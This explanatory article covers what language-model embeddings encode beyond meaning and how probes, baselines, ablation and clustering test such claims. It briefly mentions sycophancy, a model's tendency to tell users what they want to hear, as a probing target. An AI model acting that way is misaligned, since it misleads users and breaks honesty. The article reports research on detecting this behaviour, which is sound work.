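# What contextual language-model embeddings encode beyond meaning: syntax, pragmatics and surface form

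## What is a contextual embedding, and what besides meaning could it hold?

A language model is a neural network that predicts pieces of text from the text around them. It keeps a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, for each piece of its input and revises the vector step by step to make a prediction. A *contextual embedding* is this vector at one of those steps, also called a hidden state or an activation. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so people use the vectors to search documents and sort texts by topic, and researchers look in them for concepts such as truth. The vectors could also hold information about spelling, layout, grammar and the speaker's purpose, because training shapes them to predict text and all of these help with prediction.

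### From tokens to vectors

The model first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a starting vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, which adjust each vector based on other tokens in the text.

BERT, released by Google in 2018, is the best-studied case. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveys more than 150 studies of it. BERT adds two vectors to each token's starting vector, one for the token's position and one for the segment of text it belongs to. In each layer, several *attention heads* then mix information between tokens. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares each token's query with all the keys, turns the results into weights, and returns the weighted sum of the values. The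 layer adds the heads' combined output to the token's existing vector and passes the sum through a small neural network. After a few layers, the vector for "close" in "close the window" contains information from "window" and differs from the vector for "close" in "she sat close to me".

BERT's attention lets each token's vector draw on the tokens before and after it, whereas in *decoder-only* models such as GPT-2 and Llama, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In these models, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text.

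Many applications need one vector for a whole sentence. With BERT, the standard choice is the vector of a special marker token at the start of the text, but the token vectors can also be averaged or joined end to end. With a decoder-only model, the last token's vector is the natural choice because the model uses it to predict the next token. These *sentence vectors* are not interchangeable, since an average gives "the" as much weight as "window", and the last token is often a question mark.

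### Four levels in one sentence

The sentence "Could you close the window?" carries information at four levels.

| Level | In this sentence | A change at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form: the visible shape of the text | Five English words, 27 characters, a capital C, a question mark | "could you close the window" |
| Syntax: how the words form a grammatical structure | "Could" before "you" marks a yes-or-no question; "the window" is the object of "close" | "The window, could you close it?" |
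| Semantics: what the words literally mean | A question about whether the listener is able to close a certain window | "Could you open the window?" |
| Pragmatics: what the speaker does with the sentence | A request to close it; "Yes, I could" would be an odd reply | A physiotherapist puts the same words to a patient with an injured shoulder, and wants to know |

Only the physiotherapist's version leaves every character unchanged. A difference in grammar or literal meaning nearly always comes with a difference in wording, so comparing two vectors does not by itself show which difference they reflect. In the pragmatic case, the request and the medical question have identical vectors unless the surrounding text mentions the clinic, because the model computes its vectors only from the input.

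### Directions, projection and cosine similarity

Researchers often represent a concept as a *direction* in embedding space. A common method is to average the vectors of texts that have the concept, then subtract the average vector of texts that lack it.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the first higher for requests and the second higher for long texts. In some sample the requests happen to be longer than the other texts, so the average request sits at (4, 5) and the average of the rest at (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. A text's score is the *projection* of its vector $x$ onto this direction:

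$$x \cdot u = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2$$

A short request at (4, 1) scores 3.2. A long text at (1, 6), which is not a request at all, scores 5.4.

*Cosine similarity* shows what went wrong. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The learned direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the pure request axis (1, 0) and 0.8 with the length axis (0, 1). Its label is "request", but it lies closer to length. Length is a *confound* here, a property that varies together with the concept in the data.

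Real embeddings have no labelled axes, which makes such a mistake much harder to spot. Their cosine similarities should also be compared with a baseline. Rogers and colleagues report that BERT's vectors occupy a narrow cone, so two random words have a much higher cosine similarity than they would if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions.

### Why prediction rewards all four levels

BERT learns by filling in hidden tokens, and decoder-only models learn by predicting the next one. Say a character in a novel asks "Could you close the window?" and the model has to predict the reply. The reply will be in the same language as the question. The question's grammar makes "yes" or "no" more likely than a date, and its literal content makes words about cold or noise more likely. Because the question is a request, "Sure" is a better guess than a statement about whether the listener is strong enough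 to close the window. A network that discarded any of this information would predict worse, so training pushes it to keep what it can.

The evidence for surface form is unusually detailed. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text with a fixed line width. In one passage, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". The next word, "aluminum", would take it to 51, so the model predicts a line break. In a matching passage, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model writes it. To do this, the model has to count characters, although its input is a list of tokens.

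After the first layer, a linear regression on the vectors already predicts the number of characters in the current line with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). The vectors for different counts lie along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the dimensions that hold the count, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. Swapping in the average vector for a different count changed the model's line breaks.

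There is some similar evidence for grammar. Rogers and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing part-of-speech information from BERT's vectors showed that word prediction relies on it.

### Different texts have different vectors

Training may reward keeping information, but a network could still lose some, because several of its operations are individually many-to-one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the network as a whole almost surely loses none. The theorem states that the map from a text to its last token's vector in the final layer is almost surely *injective*, meaning that no two texts produce the same vector.

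The conditions are these. The model is decoder-only, with a finite vocabulary and a limit on text length. Its components are real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series describes them exactly; the activation functions of all 18 models in the paper's survey qualify. Its initial parameters come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

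$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T),$$

where $r$ is the last-token vector and $\theta_T$ the parameters after $T$ steps.

The proof treats the squared distance between the vectors of two fixed texts as a function of the parameters. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, which a random draw of parameters has zero probability of hitting. It is therefore enough to find one parameter setting that gives the two texts different vectors, and one always exists. For example, if the texts differ before the end, an attention head can carry the first differing token to the last position. There are finitely many texts up to the length limit, so the result extends to all of them at once. Training preserves the property because a gradient step cannot map a region of parameters with positive volume onto a set with none.

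Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in six models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found none. The smallest distance in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.620; the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. For two small models, they also took the ten texts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, checked more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. The closest pairs they inspected by hand were mostly copies of the same code with extra blank lines at the end. In another test, they put 10,000 random passages in front of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The last token was always the same and the predicted next word was always "dog", but the vectors were all distinct, so they varied with the earlier passage even when it didn't change the predicted word.

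Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses this to recover the input text, given the model and the vectors at every position of one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidates until one reproduces that vector. It then does the same for the second token, with the first one known, and so on to the end. On 100 texts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per text on average. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token texts exactly with a different search method, and SIPIT reached 100% in their comparison too. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for it to future work.

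Distinct vectors can still be very close, and computers round numbers. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the vectors of two sequences that differ by one extra copy of the last token get ever closer as the sequences grow longer. In Gemma 7B, the gap neared the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits. *TIDE* (2026) found that in a small Llama model, some sentences that differ in a single token have nearby vectors in all but the last few layers. Rounding can also make distinct vectors identical. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no such collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits. The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but the tests suggest that this matters little for ordinary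 text at ordinary precision.

### Better questions than "is it there?"

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had already drawn the awkward consequence. They assumed that every BERT embedding is unique (BERT is not decoder-only, so the later theorem does not cover it). The sentence $S$ is then recoverable in principle from its embeddings, and for any grammatical property $T$

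$$I(T;S) = I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The embeddings hold exactly as much about syntax as the sentence does, and the argument works just as well for spelling or tone. "Is it encoded?" therefore gets the answer yes for anything that one could work out from the text. A compressed file of a novel contains the plot in the same sense.

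Pimentel and colleagues proposed studying how easily information can be extracted. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the vector. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) measures ease as how much lower a linear probe's prediction error is than that of a baseline without access to the vector.

A feature can be easy to decode from a set of vectors yet account for little of their variation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) predicted the vectors from known features of the text, rather than the reverse, and measured how much worse the fit became without each group of features. In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still tell speech sounds apart in the top layers, but the sounds accounted for almost none of the variation there. In BERT, leaving out word identity worsened the fit more than leaving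 out syntax, and each explained some variation that the other could not. However, the syntactic features included word position and sentence length, which are surface form under the definitions above, so grammar itself may account for less of the variation.

A feature can explain more of the variance in a network's representations than another without being more important to its output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of a string of binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment of this type in which the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance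 in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%, although the network's output depended on both in the same way.

A probe can recover information from a vector without showing that the model uses it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models that count letters in words. At the word's last token, probes recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, often even when the model answered wrongly. Their accuracy dropped at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a similar gap early in the training of Pythia-6.9B. The vectors separated singular from plural subjects before the model's predictions did, because the difference lay along a direction that the output stage did not yet use. Changing the vector and observing the output, as in the line-break experiments, gives stronger evidence of use.

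Separability matters when measuring or removing one property while leaving the rest alone. Gurnee and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular parts of the space, so one can change without much effect on the other. When two kinds of information share directions, they are *entangled*, and changing one also changes the other.

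### When is it a confound?

A model needs the character count to place a line break. If a researcher collects true and false statements in which the true ones happen to be shorter, the same count becomes a confound in the search for a truth direction. The model is the same in both cases, so whether a property is a confound depends on what the researcher wants to claim, and on whether the link between the property and the concept will hold in the texts where they mean to apply that claim.

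A direction learned from requests that all end in question marks may fail to recognize "Close the window, please" as a request. But the question mark is also legitimate evidence. It helps distinguish "Could you close the window?" from a remark about what the listener could do, and a model would understand requests less well without it. Grammar is even harder to separate from meaning, because a word's grammatical position can change what the word means. For example, "close" means something different as a verb than as an adjective.

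## What does a probe's score show?

A probe can score high on a property that the model doesn't represent, because the probe may have learned the task from its own training labels, or the wording of the texts may give the answer away. Even if the vectors do hold the information, the model may not use it.

### Training a linear probe

Training a linear probe starts with labeled texts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" has the unsafe counterpart "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos ran each prompt through a model and averaged the vectors that one layer output for the last eight tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per prompt. Tsatsos then rescaled each number to mean 0 and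 standard deviation 1 over the training prompts.

The probe itself is a logistic regression. It learns a weight for each number, collected in a vector $w$, and an offset $b$, so that

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

is high for unsafe training prompts and low for safe ones. The weights form a direction, which generally differs from the difference between the two class averages, because the regression also takes into account how the numbers vary together.

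The last step is to test the probe on new prompts. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples, a probe can usually fit its training data perfectly even if the labels are random, so its training accuracy is uninformative. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, rotating which group was held out. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training groups, because picking the best of several dozen layers on the test data would inflate the score.

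The score here is the AUC, the probability that the probe rates a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and probes on four base models reached 0.88 to 0.93.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a probe might score well by learning the task itself, rather than because the embeddings encode the answer. They studied ELMo, a 2018 model that builds contextual embeddings with recurrent networks instead of attention, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech. They then created a *control task* in which every word in the vocabulary is given a random part of speech that stays the same in all sentences, so "window" might always be an adverb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word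 and memorizing its label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. When predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the network did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left part-of-speech accuracy almost unchanged at 97.2% and lowered control accuracy to 80.6%.

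Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses their identity as a shortcut.

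Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need controls but objected to this one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best possible model for the control task simply memorizes each word's label, so the task doesn't much resemble natural language.

A control task tests the capacity of the probe but does not detect flaws in the data. This limit matters more for concepts such as harm or truth. Suppose every unsafe prompt in a dataset contained the word "bomb". A linear probe that detected this word would do very well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the target property. In this example, high selectivity would not show that the vectors encode harm,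 because the probe detects only the word "bomb".

Researchers now adapt the control labels to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 cases at the main layers. The average gain in AUC was 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, so the probes use information other than position.

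### Does the wording give the answer away?

The usual check is a *text baseline*, a classifier that uses only the words or characters. Tsatsos trained the same kind of regression on counts of words and short character sequences. The best version reached an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, and the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. Prompt length alone was no better than guessing (AUC 0.51).

XSTest favours probes because its design makes keywords unreliable. When Tsatsos applied the same classifiers to prompts from another benchmark, the text baseline fell to 0.64 and the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, a margin of 0.03 to 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm.

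Other probes for malicious requests have done worse. *False Sense of Security* (2025) traced their success to instructional phrasing and trigger words. Word-count classifiers matched them, and both failed on new kinds of data. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that word counts in Gemma-3-12B's responses gave an AUC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions. Probes beat word counts by only 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma and by 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B.

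But some probes clearly outperform classifiers that use only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the capabilities a query calls for, using 220 queries with deliberately misleading surface cues. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the targeted property correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used word sequences or general-purpose sentence vectors.

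The comparison is only as informative as the baseline, so recent work uses several. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes with four baselines: character sequences, word sequences, 14 surface statistics such as length and punctuation, and the average of the tokens' starting vectors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the probe's gain over the strongest baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls for both kinds of control: random labels and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences.

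### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.05 over the text is large if the text baseline is at 0.94 and small if it is at 0.50. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore measures the gain as a share of what was possible. The *floor* is the score that a declared set of simple inputs allows, and the *ceiling* is the score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the probe's normalized score is

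$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

For a numerical target $T$ and simple inputs $O$, the floor is

$$\text{floor} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{T}_O)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)},$$

where $\hat{T}_O$ is the best possible prediction of $T$ from $O$, the average of $T$ given $O$. This is the largest share of the target's variance that any predictor could explain from $O$. The ceiling is the same quantity for the full input. A $U$ of 0 means that the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and a $U$ of 1 means that it recovers everything predictable.

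The characters of a text already determine a language model's vectors, but in practice Garg's floor is only what a classifier can learn from those characters using the probe's training examples. Such a classifier may learn that "Iowa's Dallas County" is in Iowa, but it can't place an unfamiliar town whose name gives no hint. That town may have appeared in the language model's training data. The headroom is the room left for this kind of knowledge and for anything else the model computes from the text.

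Garg calculated floors for several sets of published probes on Llama-2 models, setting the ceiling to 1. Where the table gives two figures, they are for a smaller and a larger model.

| Target | Text floor | Probe score | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide ($R^2$) | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Coordinates of US places ($R^2$) | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City ($R^2$) | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
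| Truth, from number comparisons to translations (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender (accuracy) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education (accuracy) | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| User's socioeconomic status (accuracy) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

For places worldwide, the larger model's score is $(0.91 - 0.61)/(1 - 0.61) = 0.77$. Across the world and US data, the probes recover 63% to 77% of the headroom. Spelling accounts for much of the raw score, but these results still support the claim that Llama-2's vectors hold geographical knowledge. The results for New York City, where names often contain boroughs and numbers, do not support it. The smaller model's probe scores worse there than spelling alone, and the larger model's is within the floor's margin of error.

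The same raw score can mean different things when the spelling floors differ. Probes on the smaller model reached an $R^2$ of 0.79 for both the dates of historical figures and the dates of entertainment works. The spelling floor was 0.60 for the people and 0.16 for the works, so the probes closed 46% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score for the people, and 75% for the works.

The truth probes come from Marks and Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that a direction learned from one set of true and false statements also works on others. Within a set of number comparisons, such as "Seventy is larger than forty", a text classifier reaches 0.97 to 0.99 because the number words determine the answer, so a high probe score on those statements is poor evidence of anything beyond wording. Testing the same classifiers on statements about Spanish–English translations is a better test. The text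 classifier drops to 0.49, which is chance, while the probes score 0.97, so $U = (0.97 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49) = 0.94$. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations did similarly well on negated translations, scoring 0.96 and 0.99 against a floor of 0.50.

The text classifier failed because it could learn nothing about Spanish from number comparisons. The probes succeeded with the same training examples, so the vectors must contain something that true comparisons and true translations share. It could be truth, or a property that usually accompanies it. The probes did less well on other transfers. A text classifier trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" gets every statement wrong, because the cues that indicated a true statement in training now indicate a false one. On this test, the probe on Llama-2-13B was right only 7% of the time, and the one on Llama-2-70B was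 right 55% of the time. Garg doesn't compute $U$ when the floor is this far below chance, but the 13B probe evidently behaved much like the text classifier.

### How much depends on the baseline

Garg's re-reading of Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, shows how much a probe's $U$ depends on which simple inputs the baseline uses. In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. A linear probe that predicts whether a square is black, white or empty has an accuracy of 0.74. Its $U$ is 0.33 against a baseline that uses only the move number and the square's position (accuracy 0.62), but −0.30 against one that also uses who placed each disc and ignores all flips (accuracy 0.80). When the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, a linear probe reaches an accuracy of 0.99 and closes 92% of the gap between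 the stronger baseline and perfect accuracy. The vectors therefore do encode the flips, but in a form that the black-and-white probe could not decode.

For Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. For the language-model probes, nobody knows the true ceiling, which is how well the full text could predict the target given the available examples and world knowledge. Setting the ceiling to 1 can only lower a positive $U$. The floor is also an estimate, and a stronger text classifier might raise it, which would lower $U$ for every probe. Garg treats these values as approximate because an underestimated floor and an overestimated ceiling push $U$ in opposite directions. $U$ is also unstable when the headroom is tiny. The education probe is only one percentage point below its floor, yet its $U$ is −0.24.

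A model may represent an attribute even if a probe scores only about as well as a classifier that sees just the text. Chen and colleagues (2024) probed Llama-2 for user attributes, using conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or status. The conversations were meant to reveal the attribute, and a text classifier given only the user's turns scores 0.91 to 0.98. The probe could therefore score 0.98 whether Llama-2 had formed a detailed picture of the user or had only kept the words that reveal the attribute. Separating these possibilities would require conversations whose wording does not reveal it. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2's dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90, so part of the cue was the style of the model that wrote them.

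### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's has a flaw that Hewitt had identified several years earlier. If 90% of the words in a text have their usual part of speech, a list of usual parts of speech is right 90% of the time. Suppose a set of vectors encodes the correct answer for the other 10% of words and nothing about the rest. A probe on these vectors does far worse than the list, so subtraction gives a large negative number, even though the vectors supply the answers that the list gets wrong.

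Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the baseline to the probe as well. One probe sees the baseline $B$ joined to the vector $\phi(X)$, another sees $B$ joined to zeros, and the result is the difference in performance:

$$\operatorname{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \operatorname{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]).$$

In the imaginary text, this comes to 10 percentage points.

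Conditional probing helped answer the question about ELMo's layers. Subtracting the score of a baseline that uses the word's starting vector suggests that usable information about parts of speech falls from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss came from the second layer keeping less of what the word alone reveals, and most of the information from context remained. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, part-of-speech information from context also lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

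Conditional probing does not provide a ceiling to compare its scores with, and Garg shows why this can matter. Small transformers learned to estimate an effect from several noisy studies, and a probe was used to predict the studies' combined precision from the transformers' vectors. On noisier data, the conditional gain in $R^2$ fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom, or the largest gain possible, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, because the data contained less information about the precision. The gain was 0.95 of the headroom both times, so the lower score did not mean that the vectors captured a smaller share of the available information.

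The two methods can be combined by dividing the conditional gain by the headroom. With ideal predictors, the result is never lower than $U$, because simple information that the vectors have dropped no longer lowers the score. For the Othello probes, both methods lead to the same conclusion. The conditional gain is −0.001 for black and white, and 0.18 for "mine" and "theirs".

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

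All the measures so far show what an outside observer can read from the vectors. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested what BERT itself uses in *Amnesic Probing*, by deleting a property from the vectors and checking how well the model still predicted words. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction stage. Because removing any directions may do damage, they compared the results with those from removing the same number of random directions.

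| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance, while removing part-of-speech information hurt it a lot. The results for grammatical relations are hard to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did nearly as much damage. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the damage caused by removing the property.

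The word was visible to BERT in these tests. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, as in BERT's training, removing part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting the word from 57% to 33%. The largest losses were on small grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

The result for phrase boundaries applies to the last layer. When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did affect prediction, so BERT may use them earlier and not at the end. The method also misses any information that a linear probe can't find, and it removes anything correlated with the information it targets.

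A common shortcut is to remove only the direction the probe found, which is called *ablation*. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses the vector $h = (y, y)$, which stores the same value twice, to explain why this fails. If the probe reads the first copy, ablation leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second. If the model uses the second copy, ablation doesn't change its output, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model did not use $y$.

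Jiang found this pattern in small sequence models trained to track quantities such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After ablation, a newly trained probe was as accurate as the old one. On two of the tasks, ablating one direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeatedly removing directions, as in amnesic probing, reduced their above-chance accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 4%. Jiang recommends training a new probe after any ablation, before drawing conclusions from the model's behaviour. These were artificial tasks, but the check takes little compute and applies to any model.

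Even a direction that affects the output may contain much that the model does not use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's "True" or "False" answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features from both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

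Features chosen for their influence on the answer should have more influence on it. The more telling result is that the probe's own top features had little effect on the answer, although removing them shifted the probe's score considerably more. The contrast was weaker, at 12% against 9%, when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other.

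## How far do spelling, word splitting and position shape a word's vector?

Every probe in the last section looked for a property that a researcher had picked in advance. Clustering instead groups vectors that lie close together, and the researcher then checks what the vectors in each group have in common. When researchers clustered BERT's vectors for the uses of a word, the groups followed the word's spelling much more closely than its meaning. Word splitting and position also affect BERT's vectors. Tests of newer decoder-only models use other methods and don't settle all the same questions.

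### Spelling against sense

To detect whether a word's meaning has changed, linguists can collect uses of the word from an old and a new period, cluster the vectors of those uses, and check whether the mix of clusters differs between the periods. In a 2020 competition, BERT-like models did worse at detecting changes in meaning than older models that give a word one vector for all its uses. Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*.

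Laicher and colleagues used sentences for which human annotators had judged how closely pairs of uses of a word were related. Those judgments sort the uses into senses, such as "plane" the aircraft and "plane" the flat surface. They clustered BERT's vectors for the same uses and compared the clusters with those senses and with the written forms, counting "plane" and "planes" as different forms.

Their measure of agreement was the *adjusted Rand index* (ARI). Two groupings agree on a pair of uses if both put the pair together or both keep it apart. If $R$ is the share of pairs on which they agree, then

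$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - E[R]}{1 - E[R]},$$

where $E[R]$ is the agreement expected from random groupings with the same group sizes. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Suppose there are four uses: "plane" and "planes" for aircraft, and "plane" and "planes" for surfaces. Clusters that follow the written form have an ARI of 1 with form. They agree with the senses on two of the six pairs, while chance would give 5/9 of them, so their ARI with sense is $(1/3 - 5/9)/(1 - 5/9) = -0.5$.

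In English, clusters from BERT's first layer had an ARI of 0.907 with written form and 0.022 with the human senses. At the twelfth and last layer, the figures were 0.389 and 0.116. The human senses had an ARI of only 0.017 with written form, so BERT's clusters did not match written form simply because spelling is a clue to sense.

Laicher and colleagues then replaced only the target word in each sentence with its dictionary form. The table shows the results for the last layer. Its bottom row is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the clusters and the annotations give the same ranking of words by how much their meaning changed.

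| | English, original | English, dictionary form | German, original | German, dictionary form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI with written form | 0.389 | 0.077 | 0.439 | 0.150 |
| ARI with human senses | 0.116 | 0.158 | 0.119 | 0.161 |
| Correlation with human ratings of change | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.123 | 0.624 |

The replacement weakened the influence of spelling and brought the clusters somewhat closer to the senses people had labeled in both languages. But the ranking of words by meaning change improved only in German and got slightly worse in English, possibly because German spelling had changed. The word for a farm implement appears as "Ackergeräth" mostly in the older texts and as "Ackergerät" in the newer ones, so clusters that follow spelling would suggest a change of meaning where there was none.

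A simpler method skips clustering and measures the average distance between a word's old and new uses. With the first and last layers combined, its estimates of change correlated with differences in word form at 0.613 in English and 0.730 in Swedish. Using the last four layers instead reduced the correlations to 0.068 and 0.237.

However, "written form" covers more than spelling. "Planes" differs from "plane" in grammatical number, which is part of its meaning, so the difference is useful for a model to encode. The two spellings of "Ackergerät" are a purer example of a spelling difference, but the ARI with written form doesn't separate such cases from those like "planes".

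Replacing a word with a synonym also changes the word while keeping the meaning roughly constant. In *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements*, Periti, Cassotti and colleagues (2024) swapped words in a sentence, for example "unhappiness" for "sadness", and measured how far the vector at that position moved. They divided each distance by the average distance for a random replacement at the same layer. For synonyms of nouns, adjectives and adverbs, this ratio fell from about 0.6 to 0.8 in the first layers to 0.5 to 0.6 in the last. Even in the last layers, a synonym moved the vector at least half as far as a random word did. Few synonyms are exact, so some of this distance may reflect differences in meaning.

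### First sentence or second sentence

BERT's training included a task called *next-sentence prediction*, in which it received two sentences and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the original text. The segment vectors that BERT adds to its tokens mark which sentence each token belongs to. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, suspected that these markers shift the final embeddings. Because each layer adds its result to the existing vector, they could write a token's final vector as

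$$o = \tilde{o} + c \odot s,$$

where $s$ is the sentence marker, $c$ collects the rescaling factors of all the layers, $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number, and $\tilde{o}$ is everything else. The other terms could still cancel the shift, so they tested whether it survives.

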